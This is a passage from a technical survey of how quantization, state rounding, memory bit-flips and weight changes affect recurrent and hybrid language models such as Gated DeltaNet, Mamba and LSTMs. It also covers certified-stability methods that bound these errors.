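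On average, overwriting reduces the error considerably. Suppose the keys are spread evenly over 128 directions and β_t is 0.447, the mean that *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) reports for five layers of a large model. Each write then removes about 0.54% of the squared error, so even without decay the error would fall to 1/e (about 37%) of its initial size in about 370 steps. When Kozyrev and Maiboroda disturbed each layer's state by 1%, the disturbance fell to 1/e of its initial size within 80 to 1,382 steps, although the decay gates alone would give average memory lengths of about 1,900 to 62,000 steps.

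### Four-bit weights in a large model

That model was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. The earlier public 4-bit versions that Kozyrev and Maiboroda examined kept the Gated DeltaNet layers in 8 or 16 bits, apparently because their makers feared that errors would accumulate. In their September 2026 study, Kozyrev and Maiboroda rounded both the weights and the inputs of all 496 linear projections in these 64 layers to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with a separate scale for every 16 numbers. Only the input errors change from token to token. The typical relative error was about 11% for the weights and 7.5% to 9% for the inputs.

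To test whether the errors accumulate, they recorded the inputs to the five layers during a long text. They then ran each recurrence on these inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, with and without the 4-bit errors. The median difference between the two states was 12.96% of the state's size after 256 tokens and 12.31% after 32,768.

The scalar recurrence suggests why the error stays level. If the input weight b is 11% too large, the state is also 11% too large, regardless of the number of steps or the length of the memory, because the state and its error are sums over the same past inputs. Rounding only the key, value and query projections gave a state error of about 12%, nearly the whole effect.

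The experiment measured five layers and does not establish a bound. It also leaves out errors from earlier layers, because both runs received the same recorded inputs.

Kozyrev and Maiboroda also measured the effect of rounding on the full model's loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm, in nats, of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Rounding raised the perplexity from 6.95 to 7.67 on windows of about 4,000 tokens and from 10.35 to 10.84 on a window of about 32,000, so the loss rose by 0.10 and 0.05 nats. These figures include the effect of errors in the attention and feedforward layers.

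In the long window, rounding increased the loss by an average of 0.081 nats over the first half and 0.011 over the second. Kozyrev and Maiboroda conclude that context makes the error fade. But the unrounded model's loss rose later in the window, from about 1.9 to 2.7 nats, so the shrinking gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

A model can have a lower loss than the original even though its outputs are worse. This happened when a software fault, later repaired, applied the wrong scale to some of the weights, including those of the gates. The faulty model's perplexity on the long window was 6.86, far better than the original's 10.35, but it scored 80.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 86.7% after the repair.

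A controlled comparison suggests that recurrent models are no harder to round than attention models. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters that differed mainly in the layer that mixes information across tokens. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, perplexity rose by 5% to 7% in every model. With 4 bits for both, it rose by 92% to 98% in the attention models and by 45% to 57% in recurrent models with decay. Most of this difference disappeared when they rotated the activations before rounding, which spreads outliers (unusually large entries) over many channels. They attribute the recurrent models' advantage to smaller outliers, not to errors fading over time.

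### Why the decay gate tolerates rounding

Kozyrev and Maiboroda also applied 0.1% random noise directly to the decay gate α_t, which produced a typical state error of 22%. Rounding the projection that feeds the gate caused an 11% error in the projection's output but a state error of only 3.6%.

The explanation lies in how the layer computes the gate:

α_t = exp(−λ·softplus(z_t)),

where z_t is the pre-activation, the sum of the projection's output and a learned bias. This is the same form as Mamba's transition factor. At α_t = 0.9999, a change of 0.1% is ten times the gate's distance from 1, so it either cuts the memory length from 10,000 steps to about 900 or makes old entries grow.

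An error in z_t instead acts on a logarithmic scale. Shifting z_t by δ changes α_t by at most (e^|δ| − 1)·(1 − α_t), by the inequality used earlier for the Linear Recurrent Unit and Mamba. In the experiment, rounding the projection changed 1 − α_t by 7.5%. At α_t = 0.9999, a 7.5% change in 1 − α_t moves the gate by only 0.0000075.

The inequality limits the effect of an absolute shift in z_t, so the same relative error in the projection can have a larger effect when the projection's output is larger. If the bias is −6.9 and the projection adds 0.5, an 11% error in the projection shifts z_t by 0.055 and changes 1 − α_t by at most 5.7%. If the projection had to produce −6.9 on its own, the same relative error would shift z_t by 0.76 and could more than double 1 − α_t. Keeping the bias in 16 bits, as Kozyrev and Maiboroda did, therefore helped.

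Direct noise on the gate accumulated, unlike the errors in the keys and values. The median state error was 2.3% after 256 tokens, 12.7% after 4,096 and 19.7% after 32,768. Gate noise probably accumulates, even though the 1% disturbance was rapidly erased, because it acts in proportion to what the state already contains and so keeps altering long-lived entries that new keys rarely overwrite.

Chen and He (2026), in *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the logarithmic scale by rounding the decay rates, −log α_t, on two grids. When the levels were evenly spaced in the logarithm of the rate, 2 bits kept the rise in perplexity below 0.3 on all five models tested. Spacing them evenly in the rate itself raised the perplexity of Kimi-Linear, another hybrid of recurrent and attention layers, from 9.33 to 86.9, even with 4 bits.

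### What the theory of state rounding guarantees

Rounding the state itself is a harder test, because the error enters at every step and no gate formula reduces it. Nazari and colleagues prove a bound for this case. If no decay factor ever exceeds α < 1 and η_τ is the rounding error at step τ, then

‖E_t‖ ≤ ‖η_t‖ + α·‖η_{t−1}‖ + α²·‖η_{t−2}‖ + …

This is the discrete bound with a new error at each step. It does not limit the size of the rounding errors, which depend on the largest entry in each group and therefore on errors already in the state. Nazari and colleagues observed a feedback loop of this kind at 4 bits, where noise enlarged the scale and the coarser grid then created more noise.

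For models with decay but no overwriting, such as Mamba-2, the following calculation, which is not in the paper, completes the bound. Suppose each write changes an entry by at most U. Then no entry of the exact state exceeds R = U/(1 − α). The same limit holds for the rounded state, because rounding never takes an entry beyond the largest value in its group. At 8 bits, each rounding error is therefore at most R/254, and the accumulated error is at most m·R/254, where m = 1/(1 − α) is the memory length.

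Two states between −R and R can differ by at most 2R, so the bound is useless once m reaches 508 steps at 8 bits, 124 at 6 bits, or 28 at 4 bits. A head with a memory of thousands of tokens is far beyond these limits.

Estimates of average error are much smaller because they account for errors cancelling. For a scalar decay factor and no overwriting, Nazari and colleagues prove that under stochastic rounding the expected squared error is the sum of the squared errors from each step, each multiplied by the square of the decay that follows it. Under rounding to the nearest value, products of errors from different steps also contribute. Nazari and colleagues measured this contribution in a Mamba-2 model at 6 bits and found that it was mostly positive, so the errors reinforced one another.

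Chen and He apply the same idea to the output. They assume the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, then compute how strongly an error in each row of the state affects all later outputs on average. For a constant decay factor a without overwriting, the result is proportional to a²/(1 − a²), which is 49 for a = 0.99. This is the square of the earlier factor of 7.1, minus 1 because the model computes each output before rounding the state.

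Chen and He used simulations to test the assumption that successive errors are independent. At 3 to 5 bits, successive errors in slowly decaying rows had correlations of up to 0.23, and the squared output error was 0.17 to 2.4 times the value for independent errors. From 6 bits upward, it was within 20% of that value. Chen and He call their formula a heuristic for models that round the state at every token.

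Zhang and colleagues start from the exact equation for the accumulated error. To decide which parts of the state need more bits, they then multiply each part's squared rounding error by the sum of its squared decay factors over the next 256 steps. This simpler score leaves out overwriting and any reinforcement between errors. Yao and colleagues use a similar lifetime weight.

### How state errors grow in practice

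Yao and colleagues tested whether heads with longer memory accumulate more error. They rounded the states of all 2,304 recurrent heads in Qwen3.8-27B to 6 bits and compared each head's accumulated error with its gate half-life, the time decay alone takes to halve a state entry. The rank correlation was about 0.80. This strongly supports giving more bits to heads with long half-lives, but a rank correlation measures only how closely the two rankings agree, not how fast the error grows with memory length.

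Nazari and colleagues applied this rule by storing the slower-decaying half of the heads in 6 bits and the rest in 4. For the hybrid model Qwen-3.5 9B, this increased the loss by 0.006, compared with 0.825 with 4 bits everywhere and 0.004 with 6 bits everywhere.

Another approach is to round the state less often. *LeapQuant* (2026) tracks the mean squared state error of Qwen3.5-9B over 64,000 generated tokens. The error grew throughout when the state was rounded after every token. Rounding once every 16 tokens reduced the final error by a factor of 39 at 8 bits and 100 in bfloat16. Independent errors would give a factor of about 16, and identical errors about 256. The measured factors lie in between, which suggests that errors from different steps partly reinforce one another.

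The table compares the five studies. Changes in loss are in nats and relative to 32-bit states.

| Study | What it establishes about state error | Main measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nazari and colleagues | Proves a decay bound and a formula for expected error | Median loss rises by 0.0005–0.0006 at 8 bits, 0.004–0.010 at 6 and 0.06–0.83 at 4 |
| Chen and He | Models average output error | Loss changes by 0.015 to 0.086 at an average of 4 bits and by −0.004 to 0.003 at 6 |
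| Yao and colleagues | Prove that old errors never grow; measure the link with half-life | Average accuracy on seven tasks is 80.6% with 32-bit states and at about 6.4 bits |
| Zhang and colleagues | Derive the exact error equation; model risk from decay | AIME accuracy falls from 85.5% to 83.8% at 9.9 bits |
| *LeapQuant* | Measures error growth over 64,000 tokens | Average accuracy is 84.0% with 32-bit states and 84.4% at 8 bits |

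The row for Nazari and colleagues covers three large hybrid models with rounding to the nearest value. The row for Chen and He covers their own method on three models. The rows for Yao and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues each cover one Qwen model.

The last three studies evaluate their methods mainly by task accuracy, which we cannot convert into a change in loss. Chen and He measured the loss for a method modelled on that of Zhang and colleagues, and found that it rose by between 0.22 and 8.68 nats. But they used about 5 bits instead of 9.9, so we can infer little about the published version from their result.

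Chen and He's preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its results for rounding the state at every token come from only eight windows of about 2,000 tokens. The same tests show that a badly rounded state can be worse than almost no memory. Rounding to 4 bits with one scale per row raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B by 4.14 nats, while resetting the state to zero every 64 tokens raised it by only 0.37.

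### Why 8-bit results disagree

The studies disagree sharply about how much 8-bit states hurt the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nazari and colleagues found that its AIME score fell only from 82.3% to 79.5%. With simple 8-bit rounding, the score fell from 72.9% to 38.5% in tests by Yao and colleagues, and from 87.9% to 3.9% in *LeapQuant*. The three sets of problems and the test settings differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

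The grouping of entries probably explains much of it. In a Gated DeltaNet state, one axis corresponds to keys and the other to values. Nazari and colleagues gave each value channel its own scale, so large entries in one output channel do not coarsen the grid for the others. With 8 bits and stochastic rounding, this raised the median loss by 0.0001, while a separate scale for each key channel raised it by 0.88. The simple method that Yao and colleagues tested also gives each key row its own scale.

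Stochastic rounding also had conflicting effects. It lowered the loss of all three large hybrid models that Nazari and colleagues tested at 8 and 6 bits, but it made the state error diverge in *LeapQuant*'s 8-bit test. The formula for expected error does not rule out this divergence, because it takes the size of each rounding error as given. If noise enlarges the scale, stochastic rounding can remove the bias while the individual errors keep growing.

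A small median increase in loss on short texts does not guarantee reliable long answers. Nazari and colleagues measured loss on sequences of 2,048 tokens, whereas answers to AIME problems can run to tens of thousands. A median also hides rare tokens with large errors, and one wrong token can spoil a long calculation.

### Memory faults

The grid spacing limits rounding errors, but a memory fault that flips a single stored bit can change a weight by far more. In the standard 32-bit format, 0.5 is stored with an exponent field of 126. Flipping the top bit of that field makes it 254, which changes the weight to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The general parameter bound may still hold if its constants cover such a weight, but it then allows a change far larger than any meaningful output.

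If the damaged number is a transition factor of 0.5 and the state is 1, the state exceeds the largest 32-bit number after two steps. Mamba prevents this failure by storing the decay rate as a logarithm. Damage to the logarithm can still ruin the cell's memory, because a huge positive value gives a transition factor of 0, which erases the previous state, and a huge negative value gives a factor of 1, which stops the state from decaying.

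Other bit flips do less damage. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that flipping one bit of the mantissa, the part that stores a number's digits, changes the number by at most half its size. Flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. In an 8-bit integer weight, the worst single flip changes the value by 128 grid steps, about the size of the largest weight in its group.

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer stored in bfloat16, which has the same exponent range as the 32-bit format. At a rate of one bit in ten billion, or about 13 of the model's weight bits, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell noticeably. At ten times that rate, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in all 100 trials.

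By contrast, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested OPT-125M, a much smaller Transformer with 8-bit integer weights, flipping 3 in every 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 in total. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. The models and tests differ, so the number format may explain only part of the contrast. The location of a fault matters even when errors are bounded. In the failures that Liu and Chen traced, the damaged weights multiplied an unusually large activation.

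In *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues injected random and targeted bit flips into the weights and activations of Mamba image classifiers. They concluded that such models need defences before deployment.

A defence by Ko and colleagues would make perturbation bounds useful again. It divides the possible values into ranges and stores a compact error-correcting code for each number's range. If a fault moves a number into another range, the memory system replaces it with a typical value from the original range. As long as the correction succeeds, the error is at most the width of that range, so a bound can use this width as the size of the weight change.

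## Recurrent networks and layer stacks built to have certified gains

Error-correcting memory can limit the size of a weight error, but how far that error moves the output depends on the network's gains, and most networks have no proved bound on their gains. Control engineers often want such a bound before they let a recurrent network run a pump or a vehicle. To get one, they either train the network to satisfy a stability condition or build it so that every choice of weights satisfies one. Their theorems usually cover changes in inputs or starting states, but a short argument extends them to changes in weights.

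### Incremental input-to-state stability

The usual condition is incremental input-to-state stability, which compares two runs of the same model. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a class of recurrent neural networks*, define it by the inequality

‖x_k − x̃_k‖ ≤ β(‖x_0 − x̃_0‖, k) + γ(max_j ‖u_j − ũ_j‖),

which must hold at every step k, for all starting states and all permitted inputs. The function β falls to zero as k grows, so the model eventually forgets where it started. The function γ is zero at zero and limits the lasting effect of a difference in the inputs. If γ(r) = g·r, the number g is a certified gain. For the scalar recurrence x_t = a·x_{t−1} + u_t with a = 0.999, we can take β(r, k) = 0.999^k·r and g = 1,000.

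Ordinary input-to-state stability bounds the size of a single state in terms of its input, and is weaker than incremental input-to-state stability. A guarantee against weight changes can use the ordinary property to bound the perturbed state and the incremental one to bound the gap between the perturbed and original states.

### Treating a weight change as a disturbance

As in the scalar recurrence, we can write the perturbed model x̃_k = F(x̃_{k−1}, u_k, θ̃) as the original model plus a disturbance:

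x̃_k = F(x̃_{k−1}, u_k, θ) + w_k,

w_k = F(x̃_{k−1}, u_k, θ̃) − F(x̃_{k−1}, u_k, θ).

The disturbance w_k has norm at most L_θ·ε. We can now treat the two models as two runs of the original model, one with no disturbance and one with disturbance w_k. If g is a certified gain from this disturbance to the state, and both runs start from the same state, the gap between their states never exceeds g·L_θ·ε. When each step contracts distances by a factor a < 1, g is 1/(1 − a) and the result is the discrete Grönwall bound.

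Only the original model has to contract, since the inequality compares two runs of that model. But L_θ has to hold at the states the perturbed model visits, and the original model's stability doesn't limit how large those states can get, as shown earlier when a transition factor was rounded up to 1. As with the general bound, exchanging the two models reverses these requirements.

A published gain for the input u may not apply to w, because a weight change can push the state in directions that u cannot. The proof of the gain has to include w as an additional input.

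For example, take the network h_t = tanh(Wh_{t−1} + Uu_t) with 100 units, and change W to W + E with ‖E‖ = 0.01. In a random matrix of this size with norm 0.99, 8-bit rounding with a single scale causes an error of about this norm. The change adds E·h̃_{t−1} to the argument of tanh. Every entry of h̃ lies between −1 and 1 whatever the weights are, so its norm is at most √100 = 10, and the added term has norm at most 0.1. Since tanh has a slope of at most 1,

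e_t ≤ ‖W‖·e_{t−1} + 0.1.

The gap is therefore at most 0.1/(1 − ‖W‖), which is 1 for ‖W‖ = 0.9 and 10 for ‖W‖ = 0.99. Two states of norm at most 10 are at most 20 apart anyway, so the bound of 10 is only half the trivial one.

In the second case, the norm of the changed matrix can reach 1, so the perturbed network may no longer have a contraction guarantee. The bound of 10 still holds, but we cannot use the perturbed network as the starting point for another bound of this kind. A slightly larger change can alter the network's behaviour qualitatively. If W changes from 0.99 to 1.05 times the identity matrix, then without input each unit settles near 0.37 or −0.37, depending on where it started, instead of returning to zero.

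These bounds use both a large state and a tanh slope of 1, which no single unit can have at the same time. If W is a multiple of the identity and E is 0.01 times the identity, the largest long-run gap from any constant input is about 0.16 for ‖W‖ = 0.9 and 0.68 for ‖W‖ = 0.99. Other matrices and varying inputs may produce larger gaps, so these figures show only that the bounds could be loose by factors of about 6 and 15.

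### Certifying contraction with a matrix inequality

Many networks contract even though ‖W‖ is above 1. D'Amico and colleagues cover more of them by measuring distance with a weighted norm. Let Ã be the matrix W with each row multiplied by the largest slope of that unit's activation function. The network is incrementally stable if there is a positive definite matrix P for which

ÃᵀPÃ − P

is negative definite, so that without a change in input the weighted distance √(dᵀPd) between two states shrinks at every step. For every unit with a nonlinear activation function, P must have zeros in that unit's row and column except on the diagonal. An activation function shrinks the difference in each coordinate separately, and it need not shrink a distance that mixes coordinates.

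This restriction does not apply to units without a nonlinear function. For a linear layer, the condition holds exactly when every eigenvalue of W lies inside the unit circle, so every stable linear layer satisfies it. If all units are nonlinear with a largest slope of 1, the condition is the same as an older one from the echo state network literature, which requires that ‖DWD⁻¹‖ < 1 for some diagonal matrix D.

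The matrix

W = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

has norm 2.1 and fails the simple test. With D = diag(1, 10), the rescaled matrix has entries 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.5 and a norm of 0.61, so a tanh network with these weights is contracting.

Rescaling has a price when the weights change, since we must convert the error into the weighted norm and the result back. If R bounds the perturbed state, the disturbance argument gives

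e_t ≤ ‖D‖·‖D⁻¹‖·‖E‖·R/(1 − ‖DWD⁻¹‖).

For two tanh units and ‖E‖ = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.36. With D = diag(1, 4), the certified contraction is slower, with a factor of 0.81 instead of 0.61, but the bound falls to 0.30. The scaling with the fastest certified decay therefore doesn't always give the smallest bound on the effect of weight errors.

### A semidefinite program for a fixed number of steps

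A proof of contraction gives little information about the size of the output change. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) presents RNN-SDP, a method that computes a tighter bound for a trained network and a fixed number of steps. It bounds the change in the last output when the whole input sequence and the starting state may change.

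RNN-SDP unrolls the network, treating each step as a separate layer. For any two inputs to a tanh unit, the difference between the outputs lies between 0 and 1 times the difference between the inputs. This gives one quadratic inequality per unit and step. The method multiplies these inequalities by nonnegative numbers and adds them to the inequality to be proved, that the output change is at most L times the input change. If the resulting matrix has no positive eigenvalue, L is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the smallest such L is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

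Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, with a penalty that kept the norm of the recurrent matrix below 1. They compared the bound with the largest changes that a gradient-based search found from five starting points. For a single step, the bound was less than 1% above the search result. The gap grew with sequence length and levelled off at about 30%. The largest changes among ten million random samples were smaller than those the search found, and this difference also grew with sequence length.

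Restricting inputs to values between −1 and 1 tightened the bound by only 1.1% on average. The most damaging inputs were probably already in that range, where tanh is steepest. The starting state mattered most on short sequences. Many other methods leave out this effect because they assume a fixed starting state.

To apply this method to weight changes, one would add the disturbance w_t as an input at every step and solve the program again. The result would bound the output change in terms of the square root of the summed squares of the disturbances. If each disturbance can have norm q, that square root is q·√N after N steps, so the bound grows with √N even when the true effect levels off. For a scalar recurrence with a = 0.9, disturbances of size q can change the output by at most 10q, but this method gives a bound of 23q at N = 100.

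The size of the program is another obstacle. A network with 100 units and three inputs, unrolled for 100 steps, leads to a matrix with 10,400 rows.

### Stability and recovery time in LSTMs

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has two state vectors, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each step, a forget gate multiplies the old cell state, an input gate controls what the network adds to it, and an output gate controls how much of the cell state passes into h. The gates depend on the previous h, so a change in h also changes how the network updates both vectors.

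Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, begin with a bound on the state. If f̄ and ī are the largest values that the forget and input gates can take, and ḡ is the largest new value, then no entry of c exceeds

c̄ = ī·ḡ/(1 − f̄).

Every entry of h lies between −1 and 1, which limits the values the gates can take. These gate limits give tighter limits on c and h, and repeating the calculation tightens them further. A 2 × 2 matrix then bounds how differences in c and h affect the next step. If its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, the network is incrementally stable.

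On 20 randomly initialised networks, 20 repetitions lowered the spectral radius by an average of 32%, after which the guarantee applied to all of them. The test also measured recovery time, the number of steps the output needs to return to normal after a temporary disturbance of the input. With more repetitions, the upper limit on recovery time computed from the weights moved closer to the measured time. The improvement was much smaller for a network trained on a two-tank system.

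The recovery-time theorem concerns changed inputs, but it also covers a weight fault that the hardware later repairs. Once the original weights are back, the two runs differ only in their states, so the theorem bounds how long the difference lasts. It requires the state after the fault to lie within the computed limits, and a faulty weight could push the state outside them. For a permanent change, the disturbance argument applies instead, with a separate error for c and for h at each step.

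### One-step bounds for S4

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a growth bound matrix, whose entries limit how strongly each input entry can affect each output entry. For one step of an S4 layer,

y_t = C(Ah_{t−1} + Bv_t) + Dv_t,

where A, B, C and D are the discrete matrices and v_t is the vector for the current word. The growth bound matrix then contains the absolute values of the entries of CB + D, for the effect of the word, and of CA, for the effect of the previous state. Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all entries to the training loss.

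The matrix covers one step and gives almost no information about how errors accumulate. In a scalar layer with B = C = 1 and D = 0, the matrix's entries sum to 1 + a. Lowering a from 0.999 to 0.9 reduces this sum by only 5%, but it reduces the gain over a long sequence from 1,000 to 10. The same limitation applies to weight changes, because the matrix shows only how an error in one step affects the next output.

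On a dataset of film reviews, the penalty lowered the sum for S4 from 7,375 to 4,219. Under three attacks that replace words with synonyms, the penalised model was 49.4%, 42.6% and 52.6% accurate, higher than without the penalty, although the standard model was the most accurate on unchanged text, at 88.1%. The accuracies under attack depend on the particular attacks used, so they can't be used to judge how close the bound is to the true sensitivity. Bouri and Saoud also describe another network's accuracy of 84.3% as certified, but this is its accuracy under one of the attacks.

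### Errors in a stack of layers

In a deep network, every layer's weights may change, and an error in an early layer passes through all later ones. Let g_ℓ be a gain of the original layer ℓ, and let ε_ℓ limit how much the layer's changed weights alter its output on the input it receives in the perturbed network. If D_ℓ is the difference between the two networks after layer ℓ, splitting it as before gives

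D_ℓ ≤ g_ℓ·D_{ℓ−1} + ε_ℓ.

Starting from D_0 = 0 and applying this to all L layers gives

D_L ≤ ε_L + g_L·ε_{L−1} + g_L·g_{L−1}·ε_{L−2} + … + g_L···g_2·ε_1.

Each layer contributes its own error times the gains of the layers after it. With 12 layers of gain 1.5 and equal errors ε, the total is (1.5^12 − 1)/0.5 times ε, or about 257ε. The first layer contributes about 86ε of that. If every gain is 1, the total is 12ε.

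Gains above 1 are hard to avoid in current architectures because a residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block with a gain of 0.5 can have a total gain of 1.5. The looseness of the certificates also multiplies across blocks. If two blocks each had a certificate 300,000 times larger than their true gain, a ratio like those estimated for the small Mamba models, the combined bound would be about 10^11 times too large.

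Multiplying the gains of individual layers can give a loose bound even when each gain is exact. Suppose one layer multiplies two channels by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a gain of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together leave every signal unchanged, so their true gain is 1. The second layer suppresses the channel that the first amplifies, and a single gain per layer doesn't record which channel is amplified.

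### Passing information between layers

Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, published in September 2026, replace the single number with a matrix. They stack linear recurrences with a nonlinear function on each output:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,  y_t = σ(Cx_t + Du_t),

where the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1. For a positive definite matrix Q, the weighted size of a sequence d is the square root of the sum of d_tᵀQd_t over all steps. Each layer satisfies a matrix inequality which guarantees that a change in its output, weighted by its own Q, is no larger than the change in its input, weighted by the previous layer's Q. The weights match where two layers meet, so the guarantees combine without a product of gains.

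In the two-channel example, the first layer can use Q = diag(0.01, 100). This gives a small weight to the channel the next layer suppresses and a large weight to the channel it amplifies, so the combined bound is exactly 1.

LipSSM satisfies the inequality by construction, so there is no need to check it during training. It stores unrestricted matrices and converts them with a Cayley transform, a formula that always produces a matrix of norm at most 1. It then rescales this matrix with the weights of the neighbouring layers to obtain A, B, C and D. The guaranteed gain therefore still holds if the stored matrices are rounded, provided the conversion is exact, but rounding A, B, C and D directly can break the guarantee.

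Yoshino and colleagues prove their theorem for changed inputs, but the matching weights also give a neat bound for changed weights. Replace the layers of the original network with their perturbed versions one at a time, from the first to the last. Each replacement changes the input of the remaining original layers by the error of the replaced layer, and those layers have their own guarantee. The total output change is therefore at most

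‖δ_1‖_{Q_1} + ‖δ_2‖_{Q_2} + … + ‖δ_L‖_{Q_L},

where δ_ℓ is the error in layer ℓ's output and the subscript gives the weighting. In the two-channel example, an error of 0.01 in the first layer's output adds 0.001 if it falls in the first channel and 0.1 if it falls in the second. The product rule allows 0.1 for both.

Finding δ_ℓ still requires a bound on the effect of the changed weights inside the layer, which the certified gain alone does not provide. With its main stored matrices at zero, a LipSSM layer has A = I, B = 0 and C = 0. Its state never decays, but this is harmless because the state is connected to neither the input nor the output. If B and C both change slightly after the conversion, the layer adds up its inputs forever, and the error grows with the length of the sequence. A guarantee against weight changes therefore needs proof that the state decays as well as a limit on the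 input gain.

In a first test, Yoshino and colleagues set the bound to 1 and searched networks of one to eight layers for the inputs and weights with the largest gain. The largest gains they found were between 0.996 and 1.000. Some networks in the family therefore nearly reach the bound, but a trained network can stay far below it.

The second test shows such differences. Two-layer networks learned to imitate the system x_t = α·x_{t−1} + u_t with output tanh(x_t), under a prescribed bound of 10. The table compares these networks with LipKernel, an earlier method that passes the same kind of information between convolutional layers. It reports mean squared errors relative to the size of the target.

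| α | Gain the target requires | Measured gain of LipSSM | Error of LipSSM | Lowest error of LipKernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0006 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.0031 | 0.43 |

The prescribed bound was 9 times the measured gain for α = 0.1 and 1.7 times for α = 0.9. Much of the gap at α = 0.1 comes from using a bound of 10 for a task that needs only 1.1.

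LipSSM's advantage cannot come only from its longer memory. For α = 0.1, an input from three steps ago contributes a thousandth of its original size, so LipKernel's short filters should have been enough. LipSSM took about 100 minutes to train, compared with 10 for LipKernel, and roughly 8 to 14 times as long to run. Both tests used small networks, and Yoshino and colleagues leave larger sequence models to future work.

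### A penalty for Mamba

LipSSM's matrices do not depend on the input, so the construction does not cover Mamba. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, give a stability theorem for layers with input-dependent matrices. It requires a positive definite matrix Q and a rate δ > 0 such that

QA + AᴴQ + 2δQ

has no positive eigenvalue, for every matrix A that the inputs can produce. (Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose, and the theorem also allows Q to vary with time.) The state then satisfies ordinary input-to-state stability.

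The theorem concerns one model with a changing input, but the gap between two models follows the same kind of equation, with the errors from the changed weights as its input. If these errors have norm at most w and the eigenvalues of Q lie between k_1 and k_2, the gap is at most √(k_2/k_1)·w/δ. This bound covers weight changes that alter the timescale, as long as we have a bound on the perturbed state. But if the timescale multiplies A, the decay rate δ requires a lower bound on the timescale. The log-scale bound for Mamba avoids this requirement.

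Zubić and Scaramuzza use a related condition, passivity, in training. Under passivity, the energy stored in the state, ½hᵀPh for some positive semidefinite matrix P, can rise in one step by no more than the product of input and output. For each token, this is a condition on the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and the training loss penalises that eigenvalue when it is positive.

In a forecasting model that uses Mamba for long-range patterns, the penalty reduced violations by roughly 92% in all 28 combinations of seven datasets and four forecast lengths, while the forecasting error on clean data stayed within 0.018% of its original value. Learning a diagonal P instead of using the identity matrix improved the result slightly in every combination.

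They then corrupted the inputs with noise, spikes, missing blocks and other faults. The penalty reduced violations and improved measures of the state's size, but it did not reduce the forecasting error. One likely reason is that passivity does not limit gain. A layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 is passive, because the product of its input and output is never negative. The penalty also acts only on the selective scan, not on the rest of the network, such as the normalisation and residual connections. It does not produce a certificate, because it samples the condition on training data and leaves some violations in place.

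### What certified gains cost

An incrementally stable network cannot store one bit indefinitely. If two input sequences differ only in their first element, the network's states converge once the inputs agree, so its outputs eventually become indistinguishable. The network therefore cannot solve a task that depends on an early token after an unlimited delay, although it can handle any fixed delay if its decay rate is close enough to zero.

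For the network with 100 tanh units, the gap is at most 10·‖E‖·m, where m = 1/(1 − ‖W‖) is the memory length. With a memory of 1,000 steps, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 only if ‖E‖ is at most 0.0001. To meet that limit, rounding the random matrix described earlier would need about 15 bits per weight instead of 8.

A limit on the input gain restricts memory differently. The scalar recurrence x_t = a·x_{t−1} + b·u_t has a gain of |b|/(1 − a) for 0 < a < 1. Under a limit of 10, a layer with a memory of 1,000 steps must have |b| ≤ 0.01. It can still retain a single input for that long, but the stored signal is at most a hundredth as large as the input, so noise or rounding can more easily hide it.

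Yoshihara and colleagues train with a penalty that pushes the spectral radius below 1 by a chosen margin. In the two-tank system, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 made the network recover faster from disturbances but predict less accurately. They warn that the loss of accuracy may become a serious problem for tasks that need long memory.

Their stability condition suggests why. If U_f is the matrix through which the hidden state affects the forget gate, and ō is the largest value of the output gate, the condition can hold only if

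‖U_f‖ < 4(1 − f̄)²/(ī·ḡ·ō).

With ī = ō = 0.5 and ḡ = 1, the limit is 0.16 for f̄ = 0.9 and 0.000016 for f̄ = 0.999. The forget gate of a certified LSTM with long memory can therefore depend only very weakly on the LSTM's state. Mamba's gates do not depend on the layer's own state, so its log-scale bound holds without this restriction.
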